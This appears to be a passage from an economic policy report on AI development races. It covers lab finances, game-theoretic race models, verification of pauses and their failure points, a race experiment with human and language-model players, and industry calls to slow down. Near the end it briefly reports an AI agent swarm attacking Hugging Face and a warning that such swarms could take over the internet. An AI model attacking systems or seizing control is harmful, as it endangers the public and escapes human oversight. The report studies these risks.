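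Research cost is significant when the lead is worth little. No company would spend $50 billion a year for an advantage worth $33 billion, but a company might spend that much to stay in the market, since its products would soon lose their customers if it stopped. A developer's decision to take part depends on everything it would lose by dropping out, while the prize gap helps determine how fast it wants to go.

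Research can also be expensive compared with current profits. Anthropic made about $9 billion before research spending in the first half of 2026, and spent $9.7 billion on research. In the annual example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms whose research costs a third of their profit would slow down even if racing were perfectly safe. But profits in that example grow by 10% a year when both firms race, whereas Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier. With growth that fast, a firm that slows down gives up much more future profit, so the example's threshold does not apply.

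How much money a firm can raise depends on how large investors believe the prize to be. OpenAI's operating losses are running at about $44 billion a year, though an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company uses up. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could cover that loss by selling new shares worth 3.5% of the company each year. At a tenth of that valuation, it would have to sell 35% each year and might not find buyers.

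Anthropic looks further from the limit. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, before its share sale, and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. But Herrera and Kahn point out that its commitments are much firmer than its income. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, while its contracted revenue in June was about $10.8 billion. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little notice.

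A company that cannot raise more money must take each extra dollar for safety from something else. If it takes that dollar from research, safety spending also slows the company down. Large fixed payments make a pause harder too, because the company needs growing sales to meet them. A shortage of money could therefore force a developer to leave the race, or make it less careful if it stays.

### What the accounts leave out

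Company accounts record what customers pay, so they leave out most of the military and political value of winning. A government that expects AI to decide a future war would put a value on first place that sales figures don't include. The price per word of an AI system also excludes the value of controlling it, whether to a government or to a developer. Almazora reports that a dispute over how the US government could use Anthropic's tools led the Pentagon to blacklist the company temporarily, before a federal judge blocked the move.

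Share prices also leave out some of the prize. If a company built a superintelligence, its government might tax it heavily or take it over. Investors will pay only for the profits they expect to keep, so even a correct share price could be far below what winning would be worth to the country.

Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because they can be high even when the risk is high. If everyone dies, shares and cash are equally worthless, so an investor who fears extinction has little reason to sell shares for cash.

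Finally, the people who control a developer may not want what its shareholders want. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, but no claim on profits. The company's choices could depend more on how bad the co-founders think a catastrophe would be than on the $1.7 trillion that investors could lose.

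## Race models fitted to real estimates

A few recent models replace some of the usual assumed values with estimates. Currie added Jones's valuation of extinction to a model of a race between two teams. Gan modelled three competing AI labs, and a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, covers two rival countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out when two powers would keep an agreement that special hardware on AI chips helps verify.

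The table sorts the main inputs by origin. A modeller "fits" an input by adjusting it until the model reproduces a chosen target.

| Model | Measured | Expert judgement | Assumed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currie | US value of a year of life, Japan's income in 1980 | None | AI's growth and risk, the loser's share, the lead | None |
| Gan | None | Length of the race, catastrophe probabilities, number of labs | Use and growth of computing power, size of the prize, discount rate | Effect of safety research, value of a head start |
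| *Agreements Have a Clock* | None | As for Gan's labs, plus the follower's lag and catch-up time | National payoffs and risks, cost of monitoring | Follower's own research speed, how fast it learns from the leader |
| Aarne and Petrie | None | Catastrophe probability | Value of winning | None |

### A valuation joined to a race

Currie replaced the single planner in Jones's model with two teams. Each unit of AI use makes people about 10% richer and adds a 1% risk of extinction. The team with the higher total of starting capability and AI use wins, and the loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption.

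Currie estimated b from what happened to the losers of the Second World War. By 1980, Japan's income per person was about 77% of the American figure, which suggests a b of 0.23, and Currie used values between 0.2 and 0.3. This is one case, observed 35 years after the war, when the victor had become Japan's ally. It is weak evidence of how the owner of a superintelligence would treat a defeated rival.

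The leader always wins in this model, but it must use enough AI to deter the follower from overtaking. That much AI makes both sides so rich that extra consumption is no longer worth the extra risk. With a lead of 1.8 units and a b of 0.3, the leader uses about 140 units of AI, while a planner would use 40. Consumption grows about a millionfold, and the chance of survival is 25% instead of the planner's 67%. If b is 0.2, the chance of survival is 52%. Within Currie's own range for the loser's share, the chance that the race kills everyone can therefore be above or below 50%.

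A large enough lead makes the race harmless, because the follower gives up even if the leader uses only the planner's 40 units. The lead must be at least 3.6 units when b is 0.3, and at least 26 units if the loser keeps only a tenth of the winner's consumption. But Currie concedes that the lead "lacks a clear real-world interpretation" in this model, and varies it instead of estimating it. A seven-month gap in benchmark scores cannot be converted into units of AI use. Currie's second model replaces the lead with a difference in computing prices, with the follower paying 1.6 times as much as the leader.

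### Three labs in a takeoff

Gan's model follows three labs through a "takeoff", which in the AI Futures Project's example runs from automated engineering to superhuman science. Each lab always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

In Gan's model, if a lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 25%, its takeoff lengthens only from 18 months to 22. The delay is short partly because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months however fast the lab progresses, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches each later stage. Gan also assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the rate of progress.

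Danger comes partly from using capable models and partly from training stronger ones. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage. A delay therefore gives a lab time to learn, but also prolongs its exposure to danger from the models it already has. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize worth three times what each lab has anyway, and a head start improves a lab's odds of winning.

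### How the contest and the shared danger add speed

Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the takeoff. A sum of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. When the labs put half their computing power into capability research, a one-month delay by all three labs lowers the sum by 0.083, or 8.3%. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month.

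If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, none loses ground to the others, so the only cost is that profits arrive a month later. At Gan's discount rate, this lowers the value of those profits by 0.25%. The labs should therefore keep delaying until another month would lower the hazard by only 0.25%.

Suppose that one lab delays alone. It is responsible for a third of the hazard, so its delay lowers the total by about 2.75%. Receiving profits later lowers its expected value by 0.25%, as before, and the drop in its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7% lowers it by another 2.5%. These losses equal the benefit from the reduced hazard, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

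For N labs, this balance occurs where the value of a month equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the proportional improvement in a lab's odds from a one-month head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% and π at one half. With κ at 7.5%, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

The race differs from the common rule because the labs compete for the prize and because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The table shows the effect of removing each factor.

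| | Value of a month at which labs stop slowing | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which labs count the harm to rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Ending the contest removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, but only 27 if the labs already count the harm to their rivals. The contest therefore explains 91% or 39% of the gap, depending on whether we remove it before or after the labs' neglect of that harm. The two factors multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger won't give up any advantage until the danger is three times as large.

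The common rule is a near-halt that lasts almost six years. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the catastrophe probability is still 47%. Most of the 69-point gap therefore depends on a very long delay.

Spending more on safety helps less than it would if the labs didn't speed up in response. When Gan raises the share of computing power every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond to the lower danger by putting the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety audits but no speed limit.

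Gan fixes the labs' safety share because serving customers earns them nothing in the model, so a lab that was free to choose would move the computing power that serves customers into safety. Labs might respond differently in a model with real revenue.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if every lab published its capability findings at once. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up everyone equally. This result leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

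### From 75% to 25%

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan repeats the analysis with Samotsvety's 25%. The figures for the two middle rows at 25% follow from the shares of the gap that Gan reports.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 75% | 25% |
| Race in which labs count the harm to rivals | 33% | About 8% |
| No contest for the prize | 12% | About 10% |
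| Common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |

The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Labs still race much faster than the rule would allow, and the rule still removes most of the danger. Removing either force still cuts capability research to about 5% or less, so neither would produce a race at 50% by itself.

The main cause of the danger changes, however. At 75%, ending the contest does more good than making labs count the harm to their rivals, but at 25% it does slightly less. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. A policymaker choosing between shrinking the prize and making labs liable for the risks they impose on each other would therefore decide differently depending on which version they used.

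The reason is that Gan chose κ to make labs race at a research share of 50%, because nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. At that share, a month is worth about 6% of the cumulative hazard. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75% of it, and the contest has to make up the rest.

| Full-speed risk | Value of a month | Left for the contest | Chance of winning with a one-year lead |
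|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 55% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 36% |
| 11.8% | 0.75% | Nothing | 33% |
| 5% | 0.3% | Less than nothing | No value fits |

The last column gives the chance for a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. At a risk of 25%, a one-year lead can barely matter, because a stronger contest would push the labs beyond 50%. At a risk below 11.8%, the labs would go beyond 50% even with no prize to win. If a lab's leaders believed the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, its speed could therefore be explained without a contest.

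The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff has the same danger spread over fewer months, so slowing down adds more exposure and each month of delay is worth less. According to Gan, the median forecasts in the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months, so part of that range is too short for the fit to work.

The size of the prize matters at least as much. If κ stays at 7.5% but the prize only equals what each lab has anyway, instead of being three times as large, capability research falls from 50% to 8% and the catastrophe probability falls to 49%. If the prize is nine times what each lab has anyway, capability research rises to its limit of 95% and the catastrophe probability rises to 81%.

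We cannot tell from share prices which of these cases is right. The earlier calculation from the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI allowed a prize gap of anywhere from about one-third to 28 times the value of second place, a range that extends beyond both of Gan's alternatives.

### When two powers would keep an agreement

A common rule works only if everyone obeys it, and no government can impose one on both the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement that relies on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. The processors could prove what a chip has been used for, or block forbidden uses.

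The model has two players, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both comply with their agreement. If one secretly breaks it, the other finds out and a race begins. The race ends in catastrophe with probability q. If it doesn't, the first player to cheat wins with probability p. Winning is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0.

A cheater can therefore expect U(1 − q)p, while a player that complies gets 1. The agreement holds if the first is smaller, which means

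p < 1/(U(1 − q)).

| Value of winning (U) | Catastrophe probability (q) | Agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

The top row uses Aarne and Petrie's preferred values. They started from the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and doubled it, because the survey figure includes futures in which countries cooperate. They set U at 1.5 as a compromise between a state that values resources in proportion to their amount, which might put U between 2 and 10, and a state that is content with its current position, which would put it near 1.

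Aarne and Petrie do not estimate p, but they argue that quick detection would keep it close to 50%, because a cheater would gain only a short head start. If p were exactly 50%, the agreement would hold for any U below 2, however small the risk of catastrophe. At a U of 10, it would hold only if q were above 80%.

If the probability of catastrophe is above a certain threshold, the agreement holds even when a cheater is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, but their condition gives 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not the 67% their printed formula gives.

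They acknowledge that states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. Counting defeat as 0 therefore makes the agreement look too stable. If a defeated state kept half the value of the agreement, the 74% in the top row would fall to 61%.

The same condition determines whether a country would sign the agreement. At Aarne and Petrie's preferred values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning a race would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from racing and 1 from the agreement. They suggest that joining could make sense even for this leader, but at those values the other side would have to offer concessions worth at least 8% of the agreement's value, a possibility they also raise.

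### How growing computing power shortens a pause

Aarne and Petrie treat the cheater's chance of winning as fixed, but in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cheating gets easier the longer an agreement lasts, because both countries keep adding chips during a pause.

The paper models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader cannot simply adopt Gan's common rule at home. If it put only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the leader in front is 2.5%, which lowers the probability of global catastrophe from 80% in a full race to 57%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

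A pause by both countries does much better. But if the follower secretly resumes research, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. If the follower resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is twice its lag, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. After a year of compliance, the follower has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

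The agreement fails if cheating is too likely to go undetected. As described earlier, each country's payoff is 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from racing alone. A cheater caught in time ends up in a race. Compared with a race, undetected cheating is worth 2.2 more and complying is worth 1.5 more. Complying is therefore better than cheating if the chance of escaping detection is below 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so the chance of detection must be at least 32%.

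If inspectors make an average of m discoveries per month, they catch a cheater within w months with probability 1 − exp(−mw). For this probability to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. So m can be at most 0.056, or one discovery every 18 months, and w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

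The response time shrinks because computing power grows, but the date depends on values assumed in the paper. These include the strategic stake of 4, the risk of catastrophe in each outcome, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. The next table changes only the strategic stake. The dates for stakes of 3 and 5 are interpolated from catch-up times in the paper.

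| Strategic stake | Response time needed | Restraint can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None, because cheating gains nothing | The end of the planned pause |
| 3 | 4.6 months | About month 30 |
| 4 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 months | About month 14 |

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps restraint possible until about month 32 of the planned 36-month pause, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Giving the follower as much computing power as the leader also makes an agreement impossible, because the follower could then close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. If both countries commit to the same safety research, restraint becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

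The game also treats a race as much less dangerous than the paper's own simulation does. It puts the risk at 10% if both countries hold back and 40% if both race, while the simulation gives 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than restart its own programme. Its threat to restart therefore doesn't deter cheating until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. An agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

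If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately, at month 0.1. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to enforce.

The clock also depends on what counts as losing. The game counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in the simulation, the leader finishes the takeoff first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

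### When the targets are guesses

Gan could adjust four parameters (the rate of progress, the scale of the hazard, the effect of safety research and the strength of the contest) to match four targets (a takeoff of 18 months, a 75% risk at full speed, a 40% risk under regulation and a research share of 50%). A match was therefore almost guaranteed and does not make the model more credible. Where the model could not be fitted, the failure showed only that some combinations of guesses contradict each other.

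Much can depend on a rough figure like the 40%, which AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". The figure refers to a regulation that caps each company's assessed risk, which could work in several ways, such as by getting companies to use safer designs or withdraw a model that misbehaves. Gan instead treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff, with no growth in computing power.

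The model reproduces this result only if a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. Nobody has measured anything like this effect, and the whole benefit of slowing down depends on it. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure in this model, and even a common rule would not slow them. If the 40% figure were above about 49%, labs would not settle at a research share of 50%, however strong the contest.

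The two papers also use the same takeoff model and the same AI Futures Project figures, so where they agree, they are not independent evidence.

Fitting can still show which measurements would help. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that research took up to 73% of its computing bill, rather than the 50% that Gan assumes. But when Gan refits the model to a research share of 75%, the catastrophe probability rises only from 75% to 79%, and the contest still explains about 92% of the gap when it is removed first. More precise accounts of how labs divide their computing power would therefore change the results little, but better evidence on the prize, the effect of safety research or the advantage of a head start could change them a great deal.

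Whose probability goes into the model also matters. Gan uses one number for both the actual danger and the danger labs believe in. Labs that put half their computing power into capability research might believe the risk is 75% and be racing for a prize. Or they might believe it is below 12%, in which case they would put in at least half even without a prize. Shrinking the prize would slow the first kind of lab dramatically, but the second kind would first have to be convinced of the danger.

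## Behaviour in experiments and in the actual race

We need evidence about how people behave to tell whether AI labs race despite fearing a catastrophe or because they think the danger is small. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and can compare people's choices with the theory, but in the actual race we see only the choices and have to infer the payoffs.

### A race for two pounds

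Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for the laboratory race in their July 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The two players shared an income of 4 units per round in proportion to their speed, and a player who chose Safe paid 1 unit for precautions. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so races averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

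A winner who had always been unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk and kept their income from the rounds.

If each player chooses one option for the whole race, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
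|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe player, safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe player, unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 6.8 |

The game is a deadlock at a maximum risk of 10% and a coordination game at 60% and 90%. It would be a prisoner's dilemma between about 13% and 51%, a range that Domingos and Han did not test.

Real players could change their choice every round, so Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing safe is never an equilibrium. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is unsafe once against an always-safe rival wins with a 10% risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

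The next table compares the equilibria among the four strategies with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium strategy | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always unsafe, or start unsafe and copy | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | Always unsafe, or start unsafe and copy | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | Start safe and copy | 0% | 56% |

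The predicted 0% is approximate, because players could use many other strategies. For example, against a rival who starts safe and copies, a player who is unsafe only in the fifth round can expect about 61 units instead of 59. That gain is too small to explain why people were unsafe more than half the time.

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% version later. Its participants were unsafe somewhat more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% at 60%, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The difference in behaviour was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

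An evolutionary version of the theory can match these results, but only if payoffs have little influence. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees another strategy earn 50 units more, which is half the prize, switches to it with a probability of 62%, compared with 50% if the choice were random.

### Copying rivals and falling behind

Players' choices were easier to predict from their rival's last move than from their own attitudes to risk. In one of Domingos and Han's regressions, the odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how people played.

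The evidence is weaker for the claim in the study's title that falling behind drives unsafe play. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead was instead to make another unsafe choice more likely.

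Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against treating the patterns as causal. The results therefore only tentatively support the prediction of Roussel and colleagues' model that a trailing state has more reason to race.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported results from AI language models playing this game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The shares for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22% and 33%.

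The models also responded to risk in different ways, as the following shares of unsafe choices show.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at a risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was also safe at 60%. If so, it chose the equilibrium that is better for both players in the simple version of the game, where each player picks one option and keeps it. But coordination is easier for a model playing a copy of itself than for two strangers.

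Each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people varied widely. The researchers grouped the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. Human participants showed all eleven, but the two Claude models almost always followed just two of them. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but it responded much less to what its rival had just done. An analyst who used it to simulate a human race could therefore match the average but misjudge how the race would unfold.

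The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Telling a model to act as someone with the highest appetite for risk, instead of the lowest, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also not understand the game. The researchers tested this on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

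### What a laboratory race can test

Experiments like this one can test whether people respond to payoffs as the theory predicts, and here they mostly did not. Someone who saw only that participants acted unsafely 56% of the time could not have told whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Inferring real payoffs from the behaviour of companies may be unreliable for the same reason.

The experiment is less informative about catastrophic risk because its setback affects only the winner, who loses only what they have earned. In most of the race models, one player's racing endangers everyone.

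A better experiment could give each player £18 at the start and let one player's recklessness destroy both players' money. With a prize of £2, the loss would be 9 times the prize, the same ratio as in the simplest race model. Because equilibria depend on the ratios between payoffs, the experiment would test whether people respond to a large shared loss as the theory predicts. It could not establish whether a president or chief executive considers extinction 9 times as bad as winning is good, or 900 times. We have to look at what real decision-makers say and do to learn that.

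### The calls for a slower race

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Willison. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their explanation that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

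OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI was more cautious, predicting that the world may need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future".

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow down now, and proposed three steps:

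- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two depend on coordination. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. By 14 September, the call was "gaining traction" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

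Amodei's reasons are relevant to the payoffs. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and warned that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. These are mainly reasons to think a catastrophe has become more likely, rather than that it would be worse.

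He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so they would have had little use for the extra time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, holding back reduces risk more than it used to, and the race models' results depend heavily on the size of that reduction.

Amodei expects coordinated pacing to preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead in AI, so his essay does not show how much of the prize he would give up for more safety.

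### What companies have done since

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary actions by Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the five principles, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

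In September's White House accord, six companies agreed to safety audits but not to a speed limit. Audits and embedded evaluators would make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. Meanwhile, Anthropic raised money from new shareholders in November and is committed to at least $518 billion of computing over the next decade.

Companies' past statements have been a poor guide to their actions. Musk signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and founded the AI company xAI the same year. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI more than doubled its research spending between 2024 and 2025.

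Publicly calling for restraint requires little sacrifice and may serve other aims. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader could gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. Philstar (2026) reported that, earlier in the year, critics in the industry and the White House had described Anthropic's warnings as a strategy for slowing its rivals.

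Support from a company that is behind is more informative, because it has more to lose if positions are frozen. But it may also want to slow the leader, or to influence rules that it expects anyway. The employees who signed the July letter didn't all agree either. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

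### Governments and voters

The US government's conduct has differed from its public position on AI regulation. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and legislation has largely stalled, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But officials admit in private that a completely hands-off approach is untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

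In the summer of 2026, the government acted on those private concerns. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These restrictions are better evidence than a speech because they cost American companies sales, but the cost was small compared with the possible prize. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week, so even a month without sales would have cost it less than $6 billion. The main worry was cyberattacks, so the restrictions are weak evidence of how the government weighs extinction.

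The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration. The declaration didn't commit any of them to slowing down, so signing it is consistent with almost any payoffs. The head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba has since announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

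Many Americans are worried about AI. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year in which 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

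Such polls ask whether people want safety, but not what they would give up for it. Someone who wants superintelligence to wait until it is safe might change their mind if China were about to build it. Voters in an election have to choose between priorities to some extent. Stanton reports that voters in the November 2026 midterms sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI", and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But people can be unhappy about AI because of jobs or data centres, not just the risk of extinction.

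### Is perceived risk rising?

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They say that experts raised the alarm in 2023, the public shared their concern, and governments responded with new policies and institutions.

The polls asked different questions, so they do not establish a trend. Roussel and colleagues treat the Reuters/Ipsos poll as support for the 64% finding, but that poll came more than two years earlier and asked whether AI was a threat, while the 64% finding is about whether to postpone superintelligence.

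Policy has not moved steadily in one direction either. One of their main examples, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Events since the paper came out in May 2026 support it better. More than a thousand industry employees asked for the means to slow down, the heads of rival companies backed the idea, and an administration opposed to regulation restricted two leading developers. Concern among people close to the technology has therefore probably grown.

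But Roussel and colleagues' argument requires a rise in C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the prize. Amodei's reasons are about the probability of a catastrophe, and in their model a higher probability, unlike a higher C, does not always favour restraint. Faster progress may also have made the prize look larger, which would lower C. So greater concern doesn't by itself mean that the race has moved closer to a regime where restraint is stable.

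### Why a race does not reveal the game

Axios described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma and noted that the letter's signatories believe no single lab can risk slowing down. That belief also fits a coordination game, in which racing is also the best reply to a rival who races. Economists call this an identification problem, because the same behaviour is consistent with more than one explanation.

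In the simplest race model, with its prize of 10 and catastrophe cost of 90, a 5% risk of catastrophe makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a 20% risk makes it a coordination game. Two players could race at full speed in either game. Suppose an observer initially considers the two games equally likely and thinks that players in a coordination game would end up racing 80% of the time. Players in a prisoner's dilemma always race, so seeing a race raises the observer's probability of a prisoner's dilemma only from 50% to 56%.

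Some games are easier to rule out. In a harmony game, no developer would want to race, so the race is evidence against it if developers understand their own interests. In a deadlock game, developers would prefer a race to mutual restraint, so their calls for joint pacing are evidence against it if those calls are sincere. Neither observation shows whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

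### What would reveal it

The table shows how a player would behave in each game if it chose only once.

| Behaviour | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races while its rival races | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefers a binding agreement to a race | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holds back after a rival's verified pause, with no penalty for racing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
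| Pays to find out whether its rival has paused | No | No | Yes | No |

A conditional offer to stop is useful evidence about a player's payoffs if it is specific enough for a rival to accept. A player risks nothing by making an offer that the rival is certain to refuse. A sincere offer to sign a binding agreement is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. If a player promised to stop, faced no penalty for breaking the promise, and still kept it, that would point towards a coordination game.

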